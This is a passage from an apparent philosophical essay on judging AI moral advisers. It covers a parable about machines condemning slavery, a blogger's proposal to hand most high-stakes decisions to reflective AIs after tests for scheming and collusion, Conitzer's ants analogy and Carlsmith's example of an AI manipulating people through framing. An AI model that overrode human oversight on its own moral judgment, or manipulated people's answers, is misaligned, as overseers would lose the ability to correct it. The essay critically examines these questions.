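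Two of the machines answer that the man may not keep the slave. One has learned from the judges' own rulings that kidnapping a citizen is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and it gives the same weight to what slavery does to a slave. The other has accidentally learned in training to condemn anything involving iron, so it condemns slavery because slaves wear iron chains. A third machine answers that the man may keep the slave.

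The judges deduct a mark from both machines that condemned slavery and give a mark to the machine that approved of it. Their scoring does not distinguish moral insight from a fault in training, and it ranks both below agreement with the judges' prejudice. Collecting more verdicts about slavery would only lower the first two machines' scores further.

The judges could tell the critics apart by changing the case. If the slave is tied with rope, the machine that objects to iron no longer objects, while the other still does. The judges can see that iron is a bad reason for condemning slavery without giving up slavery themselves. They can also find out that the other machine is applying a consideration they rely on whenever a citizen is kidnapped. This does not prove that the machine is right, but it gives them a reason to take its answer seriously instead of sending the machine for repair.

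This is the strongest case for something like premise 3. When a verdict looks wrong to everyone who could judge it, knowing which considerations produced it may be the only evidence that it did not simply result from a malfunction.

Even here, an argument could help a judge who has no explanation of the machine's answer. Suppose a machine prints the question "Why do you punish a man who chains a citizen and not a man who chains a slave?" A judge who thinks hard about this and finds no good answer has a good reason to condemn slavery, even if the iron-hating machine copied the question from a pamphlet. She needs to know what led the machine to print the question only if the argument leaves her undecided or she wants to know whether to listen to that machine about something else.

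The judges could also examine the insightful machine's considerations and still reject them. They might reply that slaves are slaves by nature, as Aristotle argued some people are. If they followed any machine whose strange verdicts rested on consistent considerations, they would sometimes follow bad verdicts. A machine might consistently oppose teaching poor children to read because reading makes people discontented, and the judges would find that reason respectable because they dislike discontent themselves.

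### Strange moral truths

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, thinks people today are in much the same position as those judges. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written while the blogger was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that nearly every past society made terrible moral errors and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. Well-tested AIs that reflect on ethics could eventually find moral truths that seem bizarre to people. Since people would probably ignore advice based on them, the blogger proposes eventually letting these AIs make most high-stakes decisions.

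One of its examples comes from population ethics. Totalists hold that the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. Critical-level theorists hold that an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose that this level is 10, and compare two possible futures:

| Future | Value for a totalist | Value for a critical-level theorist |
|---|---|---|
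| A million people with a welfare of 1 each | 1,000,000 | −9,000,000 |
| A thousand people with a welfare of 100 each | 100,000 | 90,000 |

The totalist prefers the million people, and the critical-level theorist thinks creating them would be a disaster. If an AI chose the larger population, the two would still disagree about whether it had chosen well, even after seeing how everyone's life went. So it may matter enormously which adviser people pick, but they could not tell from the results whether they had picked the right one.

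Bentham's Bulldog would hand power to AIs only with safeguards. The AIs would first have to show that they were not scheming, that their preferences were stable but open to good reasons, and that they could make good lower-stakes decisions, such as in running a company. Professional philosophers could compare them with the best human philosophers. Governments might also act only on plans that AIs from several companies agreed on, while investigators checked for collusion.

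Most of these tests are worth having, but they don't solve the credentials problem. Running a company well shows practical skill more than moral insight. Philosophers could recognise an AI that argues better than they do, but they disagree about population ethics, and each may rate highly the AI that agrees with her. AIs that learned the same mistakes can agree without colluding. The essay likens human vetoes over a wise AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. That would be foolish because Carlsen's wins show how good he is at chess, but ethics has no such clear test of skill.

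The essay acknowledges that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects. A follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives reasons for optimism, including that philosophy needs no laboratory and that developers could plausibly copy whatever gives humans philosophical knowledge. This is a reason to expect machines that do philosophy about as well as people do, but it is less help in recognising one that does it much better.

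### Actions that people could not understand

A better adviser might also recommend things that people lack the concepts to assess. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this by imagining humans who serve ants and must act on the ants' own ideas of what matters.

In one version, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a deadly fungus spreads, they can steer infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot use an antifungal because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans may do as they like, and they have learned to take satisfaction in killing anteaters near ant colonies. They breed anteaters on farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants.

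Nobody could explain either the antifungal or the farms to an ant. Ants that insist on understanding everything done for them lose the medicine, but dropping that requirement may get them the farms. Conitzer uses the analogy for AI that is as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants, a gap people may never face. Humans can use language, write things down and spend generations on a problem. Conitzer doubts this would let us understand everything important, but it could let us understand much more than an ant can.

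For Conitzer, much depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent machine is more likely than we are to discover them, and people may feel safer with it. Conitzer adds that the machine would also have to be inclined to act on them, and that people might not like the result. If there are no moral facts, it is less clear what would keep the machine from making harmful mistakes.

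In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. There may be no objectively correct extension, but people may still care that an AI extends the concept in a way they would endorse on reflection. Teaching an AI to do this might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it science.

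On this view, the standard is what people would accept if they thought about the matter well. But they have not done that thinking yet, and different people might reach different conclusions. The AI could also affect what they conclude. Carlsmith imagines an AI that needs to know whether some way of dealing with people is manipulative. It can predict that people will say yes if it describes the case in one style and no if it uses another. Asking them would not settle the question, because choosing how to ask might itself be manipulative.

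Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of such philosophy, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it in a way people would endorse. He does not think anyone has to solve all of ethics first. He expects people and AIs to get many philosophical questions wrong, and thinks most of these mistakes will be survivable unless they put civilisation permanently on the wrong path. Bentham's Bulldog similarly wants any early handover of power to AIs to include a legal way for humans to take it back.

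The committee could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. When its members are evenly split and would otherwise draw lots, they could follow the program for six months, then review those cases and change the rule if they no longer find it defensible. By their own standards, they would give up little, since none of them could have persuaded the others of a better answer. But they could not reverse the decision for a patient who dies waiting during those six months.
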